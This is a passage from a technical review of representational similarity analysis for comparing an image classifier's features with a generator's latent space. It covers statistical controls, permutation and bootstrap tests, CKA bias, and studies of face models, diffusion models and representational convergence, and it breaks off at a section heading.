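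In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) ran this kind of analysis on brains. They showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people and measured responses in inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. They recorded from 674 single neurons in the monkeys and used brain scans in the people. In both species, the responses formed separate clusters for animate and inanimate objects, and the animate cluster contained subclusters for faces and bodies. These shared clusters might have accounted for the whole correlation between the species, so the team divided the pairs of pictures into groups.

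| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 |

The correlations within the animate objects and within the inanimate objects show that the species share more than the division between these two categories. But the correlation of 0.51 among animate objects still partly reflects the difference between faces and bodies. It falls to 0.31 among faces, and within human faces or animal faces alone it is too small to distinguish from chance. Each of those two groups has only 12 pictures, which form 66 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest correlation.

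An ImageNet class may likewise contain subclusters. Pictures of one dog breed might split into close-ups of heads and views of the whole body, and a within-class score could mostly reflect this split. Supporting a claim about ear shape would require images with similar framing. But measurement noise can't explain a low within-class score for R and W, as it could with brain recordings.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also scored each picture separately, by correlating its distances to the other 91 pictures between the two species. About two thirds of the pictures matched significantly. The two lowest scores belonged to an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only pictures that participants had called ambiguous. The same calculation for R and W would identify which images to inspect, namely those whose distances to the other images match least between the two networks.

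### Control matrices

One can also keep all the pairs and control for a known influence statistically. The simplest control is a label matrix with 0 for within-class pairs and 1 for between-class pairs. The partial correlation of R and W given this matrix removes the effect of class separation. In the four-image example of dogs and mushrooms, the score drops from 0.95 to −0.87, because the dogs are the closer pair in R and the mushrooms are the closer pair in W.

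Subtracting from each distance the mean of all distances between the same two classes, or within the same class, removes the effect of class arrangement. A matrix of zeros and ones does not. The subtraction is done separately in R and W, with 15 means in each when there are five classes. The correlation of the remaining values corresponds to $\rho_e$ in the formula above.

A matrix of pixel distances can be used to test for a different influence. Two pictures with green backgrounds may lie close together in both spaces because of the background, whatever object they show. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how strong this effect can be. It compares two networks with scrambled weights, each made by adding a lot of random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 small photographs, their first layers had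 a linear CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs.

Their remedy is to regress the matrix of input similarities $K^0$ out of each network's matrix $K$ before comparing them:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

After this correction, the scrambled networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72. For RSA, Cui and colleagues build the matrices from squared Euclidean distances and compare the triangles of the corrected matrices using Spearman correlation.

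The published regression has no intercept, which is a problem because the distances are all positive. Suppose the distances in R, in W and between the pixels are unrelated, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The regression gives $\hat\alpha \approx 0.99$ for both R and W, so it subtracts nearly the full pixel distances from both. The two corrected matrices then correlate at about 0.5, although the originals were uncorrelated. Including an intercept, as an ordinary partial correlation does, avoids this.

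The correction also helps mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of scrambled networks. In the first two of eight blocks, every trained pair did so with corrected RSA, but many did not with ordinary RSA. From the fourth block on, no pair did so with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks may really differ in their deeper layers because the two data sets contain different classes. The relation between pixel distances and deep features may also be too complicated for a linear correction.

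For the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a pixel control will therefore probably change the score little, and passing it is weak evidence of shared high-level features. The interpretation of a drop in the score also depends on the claim. Agreement about background colour is useful for translating features into style codes, but it does not support the claim that both spaces represent abstract concepts.

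Brain data show that visual similarity can produce a substantial correlation without shared classes. In human scans by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, early visual cortex barely separated animate from inanimate objects, but its distances still correlated at 0.38 with those of inferior temporal cortex. The team's image-based controls went beyond pixels to include silhouettes, blurred versions, colour histograms and a model of early visual cells, but none reproduced the category clusters.

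An untrained classifier is a further control that requires no assumption about which image properties matter. This control computes the RSA score between W and the features that a ResNet-50 with random weights produces for the same generated images. This network has learned nothing, so any agreement must come from the images and the network's architecture. If the trained ResNet-50 scores 0.85 and the untrained one 0.80, training accounts for little of the match.

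### Permuting image labels

Chance can produce much larger correlations than the count of 124,750 pairs suggests, because pairs that share an image are not independent. Suppose that some of the 500 images are unusual and lie far from everything else, so that $D_{ij} = a_i + a_j$ in R and $D_{ij} = b_i + b_j$ in W. The correlation of the two matrices then equals the correlation of the 500 values of $a$ with the 500 values of $b$. For unrelated spaces, its standard deviation is 0.045, about sixteen times the value of roughly 0.003 for 124,750 independent pairs.

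A permutation test, which statisticians call the Mantel test when they apply it to distance matrices, takes this dependence into account. Keep the matrix of R as it is, and shuffle which image each style code belongs to. This reorders the rows and columns of W's matrix together, so it remains a valid distance matrix with all its internal dependencies. Recompute the score and repeat $K$ times. With $s$ for the observed score and $s^{(k)}$ for the shuffled ones, the p-value is

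$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{K+1},$$

as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it for similarity scores in general. With 10,000 shuffles, the number that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, it can't fall below about 0.0001.

Nili and colleagues describe label shuffling as a fixed-effects test, which means its conclusion applies only to the subjects tested. The test is appropriate for comparing one classifier with one generator, but a significant result for ResNet-50 is not evidence about other classifiers.

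Shuffling all images tests only whether R and W are related at all, and class separation alone would pass that test. A better test shuffles images only within their own class. Each style code then moves to another image of the same class, which removes the within-class match but preserves class separation and class arrangement. The shuffled scores no longer centre on zero. In the five-class model with $d = 5$ and no differences in class arrangement, they centre on 0.80. If the true within-class correlation is 0.5, the observed score is 0.90, so within-class variation contributes 0.10.

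A separate test is needed to show whether the two spaces arrange the classes similarly. It computes the mean of each class in both spaces, correlates the two matrices of distances between means, and compares the result with the correlations obtained by shuffling the class labels in one matrix. With five classes there are only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120, or about 0.008, however well the arrangements match. With twenty classes this limit is negligible, and there are 190 distances to compare.

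A permutation test must also repeat any selection the analyst made. The highest of 50 independent chance scores is, on average, 2.2 standard deviations above their mean, so an analyst who compares W with 50 layers of a classifier and reports only the best score can get a high one by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore take the maximum over all layers in every shuffle and compare the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. An analyst who tries several within-space measures and keeps the highest score must likewise repeat that selection in every shuffle.

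### Resampling images and classes

A permutation test shows whether a relation exists but not how precisely the score measures it. A bootstrap can estimate that precision by repeatedly drawing images from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, and recomputing the score each time. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary with other images.

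Some images appear twice in such a sample, and the distance between an image and its own copy is zero in both spaces. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* leaves these distances out, and its simulations confirm that this gives a good estimate of the spread. On average, one pair in $n$ consists of an image and its copy. Keeping these pairs would matter little with 500 images, but with 20 images they would make up 5% of all pairs and inflate the score just as the diagonal does.

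Resampling images only shows how the score would vary with other images of the same classes. Generalising to other classes requires resampling the classes too, drawing classes first and then images within each. Pairs from two copies of the same class still count as within-class. With five classes, this bootstrap is unreliable because there are only 126 different samples of classes. Repeated fresh draws of classes, as in the 100 runs by Wehrheim and colleagues, show this variation more directly.

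If several retrained copies of the classifier are available, one can resample those too, in the role that human subjects play in neuroscience. Resampling copies and images at once overstates the variance, however. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* shows that the simple two-way bootstrap counts one component three times, namely the part specific to each combination of subject and image. It gives a correction, which for copies and images reads

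$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\big(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{copies}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{images}}\big) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}},$$

where the terms on the right are the variances from resampling only the copies, only the images, and both.

### Few images and many dimensions

Some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated spaces if there are few images and many dimensions. The problem is well documented for linear CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two random matrices with $N$ images and $P_1$ and $P_2$ dimensions, which simplifies to

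$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}.$$

For 2,048 classifier units and 512 style coordinates, the values are as follows.

| Images | Linear CKA of unrelated random spaces |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | 0.16 |
| 25,000 | 0.04 |

The bias comes from the diagonal of the two matrices of inner products. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of an image's vector, which is large and positive in any space. Real features and style codes vary mostly along a few directions, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Their bias should therefore be smaller than in the table, but it can still be serious. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with human brain recordings, and for one type of recording the ordinary CKA was the same whether or not they shuffled the images. A debiased version was zero for all shuffled data.

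With enough images, debiased CKA works well on layers as wide as ResNet-50's. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 images to compare penultimate layers with 1,024 or 2,048 units. With shuffled pairs, the debiased CKA was at most 0.0005.

Gröger and colleagues argue that measures based on all pairwise distances have the same kind of baseline, and they class RSA among the distance-based measures. Whether RSA has this baseline depends on the version. If it uses a single triangle of each distance matrix, without the diagonal, and compares the two lists by Pearson or Spearman correlation, the average score over all possible shuffles is exactly zero, regardless of the number of dimensions. Under a random shuffle, each distance in R is equally likely to be matched with any distance in W, so its expected match is the mean of W's list and the covariance averages to zero. The average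 need not be zero for cosine similarity between the lists or for a correlation that includes the diagonal.

For measures that have a baseline, Gröger and colleagues set a threshold from the shuffled scores. They count any score below the threshold as zero and rescale the rest so that the maximum is still 1. After this calibration, much of the evidence that larger networks converge on the same global geometry disappeared, but agreement on which items are near neighbours remained.

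Class structure can also inflate nearest-neighbour measures. For two unrelated spaces containing the same $n$ images, the expected overlap between an image's $k$ nearest neighbours in each space is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.02 for ten neighbours among 500 images. If the classes are well separated in both spaces, all ten neighbours come from the 99 other images of the same class, and the expected overlap rises to 0.10 even if the spaces are unrelated within each class.

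Sampling can also bias a score downwards. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly matched spaces when it uses only a sample of both the images and the units. This matters for brain recordings, which cover a small fraction of all neurons. It would matter for R only if someone used a random subset of the 2,048 units to save computation.

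### Reference scores from retrained networks

Even after these controls, it is hard to say whether a score of 0.6 is high. One useful reference is the score between two copies of the same classifier that differ only in their random starting weights. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and compared all 45 pairs on 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. They report squared Pearson correlations, so the table also gives the square roots, which are comparable with RSA scores.

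| Within-space measure, final layer | All pairs of images | Class means only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 44% ($r \approx 0.67$) | 88% ($r \approx 0.94$) |
| Euclidean distance | 74% ($r \approx 0.86$) | 95% ($r \approx 0.98$) |

The copies classified images about equally well and agreed closely on which classes are near each other. They agreed much less on individual images, and Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement on within-class distances fell steeply from early to late layers. The class means matched significantly better than the means of random groups of images, so averaging many images per class doesn't explain their close match. The copies probably agree more on classes than on individual images because a classifier has to separate its classes, but its training hardly constrains where each image lies within its class.

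So if two copies of ResNet-50 also differ in their within-class distances, we can't expect a generator to match either of them closely. Suppose each copy's distances consist of a part common to all copies and a part of its own, and two copies correlate at $c$. A space containing only the common part would correlate with each copy at $\sqrt{c}$. For $c = 0.67$ the limit is 0.82, unless the generator also shares some of the part specific to one copy. An R–W score of 0.6 would be fairly good compared with that limit.

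The reference depends on the network. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of AlexNet, an older classifier, on ImageNet, and the copies shared 84% of the variance in the penultimate layer, a correlation of about 0.92. There seems to be no equivalent figure for ResNet-50 on StyleGAN-XL's images, although training a few copies would be straightforward.

The study also gives mixed evidence on how much class separation raises a score. Training with 60% dropout, which randomly switches off units, raised the shared variance in All-CNN-C from 44% to 65% and tightened the class clusters, as the formula for class labels would predict. But across the layers of the ordinary networks, agreement was lower where the classes were better separated ($r = -0.92$). The early layers agreed well without much class structure, presumably because they stay close to the pixels. Networks with strong class clusters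 can therefore still score low if they disagree enough within those clusters.

A reference score is valid only for the images used to compute it. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 very different classifiers on ImageNet's validation photographs. On 46.0% of the photographs, at least 10 of the 11 classifiers were right, and on another 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. The classifiers appeared to make similar errors largely because of these photographs. Without them, many pairs agreed on their errors hardly more than chance would predict.

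Their main measure concerns predicted labels, and they report no RSA on the reduced set. Still, generated images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly probably include many easy ones. To test whether easy images account for the match, one could compute the R–W score and the score between retrained copies on the same images, and then again on only the harder ones.

### Can RSA tell different kinds of network apart?

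*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that shared class labels alone don't determine the RSA score. If they did, any two good ImageNet classifiers would score as similar. The paper compares the penultimate layers of 35 vision models trained on ImageNet, drawn from six families, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and transformers trained without them. It tests whether models score higher with others in their own family than with models from another family.

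They measured the separation in three ways. The index $d'$ is the difference between the mean within-family and between-family scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if each model lies much closer to its own family than to the other. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair, so 0.5 is chance.

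| Similarity measure | $d'$ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching of single units | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes (best rotation) | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

RSA separated the families best on all three, most clearly on the silhouette score. Measures that allow a more flexible fit between two spaces separated them less well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes models of one family should resemble each other, although models from different families may sometimes learn similar representations.

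The result makes it less likely that R and W score high merely because both networks learned from ImageNet. But Wu and colleagues report how well the families separate, not the scores themselves, so two different families might still score 0.7 with each other. They also used all pairs of images without splitting them by class. The families could differ only in how tightly they cluster each class, since training without labels does less to encourage tight clusters. RSA would detect that difference even if it detected nothing about how images vary within a class.

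## What have comparisons with other generators and classifiers found?

Photographs of faces all show the same kind of object, so two networks can't get a high similarity score on them merely by separating categories such as dogs and trucks. Faces still form groups, for instance by sex or age, but the gaps between these groups are presumably smaller than those between ImageNet classes. Most face studies that include both a generative model and a classifier compare each with people's judgements, and only secondarily with each other. Some studies compare diffusion models directly with other networks, but mainly with encoders trained without class labels.

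### The Basel Face Model

In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) used the Basel Face Model (BFM), a graphics program rather than a neural network. It describes a face by coordinates for its three-dimensional shape and texture, and renders a picture from them. The coordinates serve as the model's latent space and come from a principal component analysis of 3D scans of 200 adults, which finds the directions along which the scans vary most. One unit along an axis is one standard deviation among the scanned people, so the axes have a natural scale, unlike those of W.

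Jozwik and colleagues generated 232 pairs of faces, all in frontal view and under the same lighting. The pairs covered all combinations of eight distances from the average face and eight angles between the two faces. Twenty-six people arranged the pairs on a touchscreen by how different the two faces looked, eight pairs at a time. The researchers correlated these judgements with the distances between the same faces in 16 models, which included the BFM's own coordinates, raw pixels, and several versions of VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier.

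Distance in the BFM's latent space predicted the judgements well. A straight line had a goodness of fit of 0.82. An S-shaped curve fitted better, at 0.86, because people distinguished less finely among very similar and very different pairs. VGG-Face, a VGG-16 trained to identify people in photographs, predicted the judgements best. Both it and an active appearance model, which describes a face by landmarks and texture in the two-dimensional image, did significantly better than the BFM. No other model beat the BFM.

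It doesn't follow that VGG-Face and the BFM match each other. If one model's distances correlate with people's judgements at $a$ and another's at $b$, the correlation between the two models can be as low as

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

The minimum is 0.62 for $a = b = 0.9$, 0.28 for 0.8, and just below zero for 0.7. Two models that each match people at 0.7 could therefore be unrelated, because each could capture a different part of what people see.

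Jozwik and colleagues tested a weighted combination of all 16 models on new people and new faces, and it predicted their judgements no better than the best single model. Each model explained very little variance that the others did not. So the models probably predict people's judgements from largely the same differences between faces.

The team also correlated the models directly with one another. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.99 and averaged 0.81. That average is the closest thing to an RSA score between a generator's latent space and supervised classifiers on faces, but it covers all 16 models, including some that only measure the positions of facial features.

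The choice of faces also helped every model. Some pairs in the study were identical and others were at least 40 units apart. Faces drawn at random from a normal distribution over the BFM's 398 shape and texture coordinates would be about 28 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Almost any reasonable measure can tell identical faces from very different ones, so a wide range of distances produces high correlations even between models that disagree on finer comparisons.

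### Pairs of faces on which networks disagree

A later study by some of the same researchers looked for those finer comparisons. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture on different tasks:

- Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from BFM images.
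- Two were encoders of variational autoencoders, which learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again from photographs or BFM images.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the BFM coordinates, pose and lighting from a picture.
- One learned to classify ImageNet objects.

Each test set contained 144 faces in 72 pairs. No face appeared in two pairs, which avoids the dependence between distances that complicates ordinary RSA. The faces came from the BFM in frontal view, the BFM in varied poses, or StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues used StyleGAN3 only as a source of pictures and did not test its latent space.

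Half of the sets contained random faces. For the other half, the team optimised the faces so that the six networks would disagree about which pairs were most different. The procedure treats each network in turn as if it had produced the data. It measures how well a second copy of that network, trained from a different random start, predicts the distances ($\psi_{\text{copy}}$), and how well the best rival network does ($\psi_{\text{rival}}$). It then adjusts the faces to increase

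$$u = -e^{-10(\psi_{\text{copy}} - \psi_{\text{rival}})}.$$

This value is −1 if the copy and the rival do equally well, −0.007 if the copy leads by 0.5, and −2.7 if the rival leads by 0.1. The optimisation therefore concentrates on networks that are still easy to confuse. Using a second copy prevents the optimisation from exploiting quirks of a single training run.

Guo and colleagues compared the networks directly by computing Spearman correlations between the distances in all their layers. They show the result as a map and give no coefficients in the text. On random faces, layers from different networks were mixed together, and the early layers were especially close. On the optimised faces, each network formed its own cluster.

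The comparison with people involved 864 participants, 12 for each of 72 sets of faces.

| Test faces | Random pairs | Pairs optimised for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BFM, frontal | No significant differences between networks | BFM identification and BFM autoencoder worse than the other four |
| BFM, varied pose | Inverse rendering, BFM identification and photograph autoencoder did best | Inverse rendering and photograph autoencoder did best |
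| StyleGAN3 | Photograph identification did best | Photograph identification and object classification did best |

With all conditions combined, the networks trained on inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object classification predicted people's responses best, with no significant differences among the three. However, their distances on the optimised faces clearly differed. Networks can therefore match people about equally well with different geometries, partly because they do best on different faces.

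A high RSA score between ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL on random images could therefore hide considerable disagreement. One could search for it by adjusting style codes until pairs of images were close in W but far apart in R, or the reverse. If a second ResNet-50, trained separately, gave the same result on these pairs, the disagreement would not be an accident of one training run. A score on such pairs would describe the worst case rather than typical images, so it would supplement the ordinary score.

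### StyleGAN and face-recognition networks

Three conference abstracts come closer to comparing R with W because they use a trained generator's latent space. They should count as preliminary evidence.

In *Visualizing the Other-Race Effect with GAN-based Image Reconstruction*, Shoura, Walther and Nestor (2024) collected similarity ratings of generated faces from 106 East Asian and white participants. They compared the structure of the ratings with StyleGAN2's latent space and two face-recognition models, VGG16 and InsightFace. They conclude that GANs capture aspects of face recognition that the existing models miss, but the abstract gives no coefficients.

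In *Exploring Semantic and Visual Information in Face Perception and Self-Perception* (De, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 40 women rated familiar and unfamiliar faces, including their own. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, and StyleGAN explained partly overlapping aspects of the ratings, which suggests that their geometries are similar in some ways but not interchangeable. StyleGAN2 explained the ratings better than StyleGAN3, so the result depends on the specific generator as well as the type of model.

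Some of the separate contribution could come from the latent space being stretched unevenly, rather than from information that ArcFace lacks. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination*, found this unevenness in Arc2Face, a diffusion-based face generator. They generated series of faces that moved away from 240 starting faces, and 40 people judged whether pairs showed the same person. The angle between latent vectors captured 76% of the explainable variance in the judgements, but people's sensitivity to a change of a given size depended on the starting face and the direction of the change.

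Shimizu, Ienaga and colleagues (2022) also report in *Human latent metrics* that distance in a GAN's latent space correlates with the differences people perceive between faces. This supports using latent distances, but it is not evidence that a classifier arranges the same faces in the same way.

### One architecture between classification and generation

Most comparisons of generators with classifiers vary more than the task. ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL, for example, also differ in architecture and size, so the difference in task may not be the only cause of a mismatch between them. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied only the balance between generation and classification.

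They used joint energy-based models (JEMs), which turn an ordinary classifier into a generative model. Adding the same number to a classifier's score $f_y(x)$ for every class $y$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so classification makes no use of the overall level. A JEM uses it to represent how probable the image itself is:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

For example, an image with class scores of (2, 1) and another with scores of (5, 4) get the same class probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, but a JEM assigns the second image about 20 times the probability of the first. To produce an image, a JEM starts from some input and changes it in small, partly random steps towards more probable images.

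Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions, with a weight $\alpha$ from 0 (only classification) to 1 (only generation). They compared each version with people on six kinds of task, including judging the similarity of distorted image patches, judging gloss, and classifying objects whose shape and texture conflict. The version closest to people always had an intermediate weight. The best weight was 0.3 for the image regions that people find informative, 0.8 for people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 for the rest.

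The gloss experiment shows why these comparisons need to control for architecture. An earlier study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a supervised ResNet did. Among the JEMs, however, the pure classifier beat the pure generative model, and a version with $\alpha = 0.5$ beat both models from the earlier study. The generative model's advantage in the earlier study may have come from its architecture.

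These results measure alignment with people, and Chang Ortega and colleagues don't report how similar the 11 versions are to one another. RSA between the versions would be easy to run and would show how much geometry changes with the task alone. But it wouldn't replace a comparison with W, because a JEM doesn't produce images from a separate latent vector.

### The latent space of a diffusion model

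In a diffusion model, too, it is less obvious than in StyleGAN which vector to compare with a classifier's features. SiT, which generates ImageNet pictures with a transformer, is a useful example. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, studied SiT at 256 by 256 pixels. An autoencoder first compresses the picture to a vector $z$ of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. SiT then learns to remove noise from mixtures of the form

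$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $t$ is the noise level. At $t=0$ the vector is the clean compressed picture, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works back to $t=0$.

The initial noise plays the role closest to that of a GAN's latent vector, since it determines the picture once the class and sampling procedure are fixed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites findings that separately trained diffusion models can generate nearly the same image from the same noise, so the noise is a more reproducible code than the arbitrary coordinates of W. But it is a poor basis for RSA. It contains no class information, because the model receives the class separately, and two random noise vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Distances between compressed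 pictures $z$ vary more, but $z$ is an encoding of the finished image and reveals little about what SiT has learned.

The best counterpart to the classifier's features is SiT's hidden state, the activations of one of its layers. The largest version has 28 layers, each with 1,152 numbers for each of 256 image patches. Averaging over the patches gives one vector per image, just as ResNet-50 averages over positions. Unlike a style code, a single hidden state can't produce a finished picture by itself, because SiT runs its network many times to generate a picture and each step has its own hidden state. High similarity with a classifier would therefore not lead directly to a linking network like the one for StyleGAN-XL.

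The choice of layer makes a large difference. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the averaged hidden states of each layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 20 of 28 and then fell quickly. They suggest that the last layers must discard some information about the object to produce fine detail. So an RSA score from the last layer could be low even if an earlier layer matched a classifier well.

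The score will also depend on the noise level, although there seem to be no published measurements of this. A calculation on the input shows what to expect. If every image gets the same noise vector, the noise cancels in each difference:

$$z_t - z_t' = (1-t)(z - z').$$

All distances shrink by the same factor, which RSA ignores. If each image gets its own noise, the noise also adds random variation to the distances. Suppose the squared distances between clean pictures have a mean of 8,192, which corresponds to entries of variance 1, and a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. The squared distances between noisy pictures would then correlate with those between clean pictures at 0.98 for $t=0.5$, 0.47 for $t=0.8$ and 0.11 for $t=0.9$.

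The hidden states are a non-linear function of the input, so these numbers don't apply to them exactly. A study should still report $t$, whether the images shared their noise, and which class label the model received. If the model received each image's own label, part of the class structure in the hidden states would come from that label.

### Diffusion features and encoders trained without labels

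Yu and colleagues compared SiT with DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, meaning that it learned from images without class labels. Their result therefore doesn't show how well SiT would match ResNet-50. Wu and colleagues found that RSA separates label-trained convolutional networks from label-free transformers, which is a reason not to treat ResNet-50 and DINOv2 as equivalent.

The comparison used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that includes a pair of images only if one is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other in both spaces. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, $k$ was 10 and the sample was 10,000 images. CKNNA therefore used at most 100,000 of the nearly 100 million ordered pairs (0.1%), whereas RSA uses every pair. With the same $k$ and only 1,000 images, the neighbours would come from a much wider region, so scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

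SiT had some similarity to DINOv2 without being trained to match it. It matched DINOv2 better than MAE, a self-supervised encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, but less well than MoCov3, another self-supervised encoder. Yu and colleagues therefore call the match weak. Larger models and longer training improved it, but it stayed below MoCov3's even after seven million training steps. Yu and colleagues report similar findings for DiT, a related diffusion transformer.

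Class clusters, which inflate neighbour-based scores, might also account for part of this match. If the 10,000 images covered ImageNet's 1,000 classes evenly, each class would have only ten, too few for shuffling within classes to be informative. A test of this would need fewer classes with many images each.

Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used the task of picking the odd one out of several images. Latent diffusion models, which include SiT, matched people's choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did. However, two kinds of network that match people equally well on such a task could still have quite different geometries.

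### Similarity as a training goal

Having found a weak match, Yu and colleagues trained diffusion models to have a stronger one. Their method, representation alignment (REPA), gives the clean picture to DINOv2 and the noisy version to the diffusion model. A small trainable network $h$ translates the diffusion model's hidden state for each patch, and an extra loss rewards similarity with DINOv2's features for that patch:

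$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(y_n,\, h(s_n)\big).$$

Here $y_n$ is DINOv2's feature vector for patch $n$, $s_n$ is the hidden state for the same patch, $N$ is the number of patches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra loss.

REPA substantially raised the CKNNA between the hidden states and DINOv2, even at layer 8. The geometry of the hidden states therefore changed, even though the loss applies only to their translated versions and $h$ could in principle have produced most of the alignment itself. With REPA, the largest SiT also needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the quality it otherwise reached after 7 million.

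A high similarity score for a model trained with REPA mostly shows that the training succeeded. It isn't evidence that generators and encoders arrive at similar geometries on their own, and neither is a match with StyleGAN-XL, since its training also used classifiers. The gain in training speed is more informative. If generation needed features that conflict with DINOv2's, aligning the model with DINOv2 should have made its images worse. This suggests that the features are at least compatible in the early layers, though a diffusion model might also benefit from any good additional training signal.

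Later work has examined which kind of similarity helps. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, REPA-E trains the autoencoder together with the diffusion model and uses CKNNA as an indicator of image quality. A 2026 comparison of 27 encoders found that an encoder's usefulness for REPA depended much more on how its patch features relate to one another within an image than on how well a linear classifier could predict object classes from its features.

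A matrix of cosine similarities between every two patches of an image measures this spatial structure. With 256 patches, the matrix has 32,640 distinct pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that losses that make a generator's matrix resemble the encoder's also improve generation. Such a loss is close to RSA, but it compares patches instead of images and uses the score as a training objective.

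ResNet-50's penultimate layer averages over positions, so the features in R no longer contain the relations between patches. If encoders and generators are most similar in these relations, RSA on R will miss that similarity, and comparing the last feature maps before averaging might find a closer match. That comparison would suit diffusion models better than StyleGAN, because a style code has no patches.

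### The dispute over convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text, because they approach the same statistical model of reality. If this is right, a match between a generator and a classifier needs no special explanation.

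Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis with their calibrated scores, which correct for network width and the number of layers compared. After this correction, representations still had similar near neighbours, even between images and text, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which only neighbourhood relations converge.

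Each of the four pictures of dogs and mushrooms has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, although the finer distances don't match.

The trend that Yu and colleagues found for diffusion models is unlikely to be an artefact of model size. CKNNA relies on near neighbours, whose chance overlap doesn't depend on a network's width. With ten neighbours and 10,000 images, that overlap is only 0.001. Training the same model for longer also raised its similarity to DINOv2, and training changes neither width nor depth. This supports the view that one family of generators and one encoder converge on which images are neighbours, but it doesn't show whether their global geometry converges too.

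*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the contrast between global and local measures mixes two differences. The global measures in the dispute, such as CKA and Procrustes distance, compare the sizes of distances, while the successful local measures compare which items are neighbours. The global trend could therefore have disappeared because the global measures include distant pairs or because they require distances to match in size.

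RSA with Spearman correlation separates these two differences because it covers all pairs of images but uses only the order of their distances. If Spearman scores rose with the size of the generators and classifiers while Pearson scores stayed flat, the disagreement would lie mainly in the sizes of distances. If both scores stayed flat while the overlap of near neighbours rose, the networks would be converging only locally, and a score over all pairs would be a poor way to detect it.

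## Does a high correlation mean that one space can be mapped linearly onto the other?

Wehrheim and colleagues took a high RSA score as a reason to try a linear map from R to W. If the distances in the two spaces match perfectly, such a map must exist. A score of 0.9 or even 0.99 doesn't guarantee a good linear map, though one can exist even when the score is low.

### When the distances are exactly proportional

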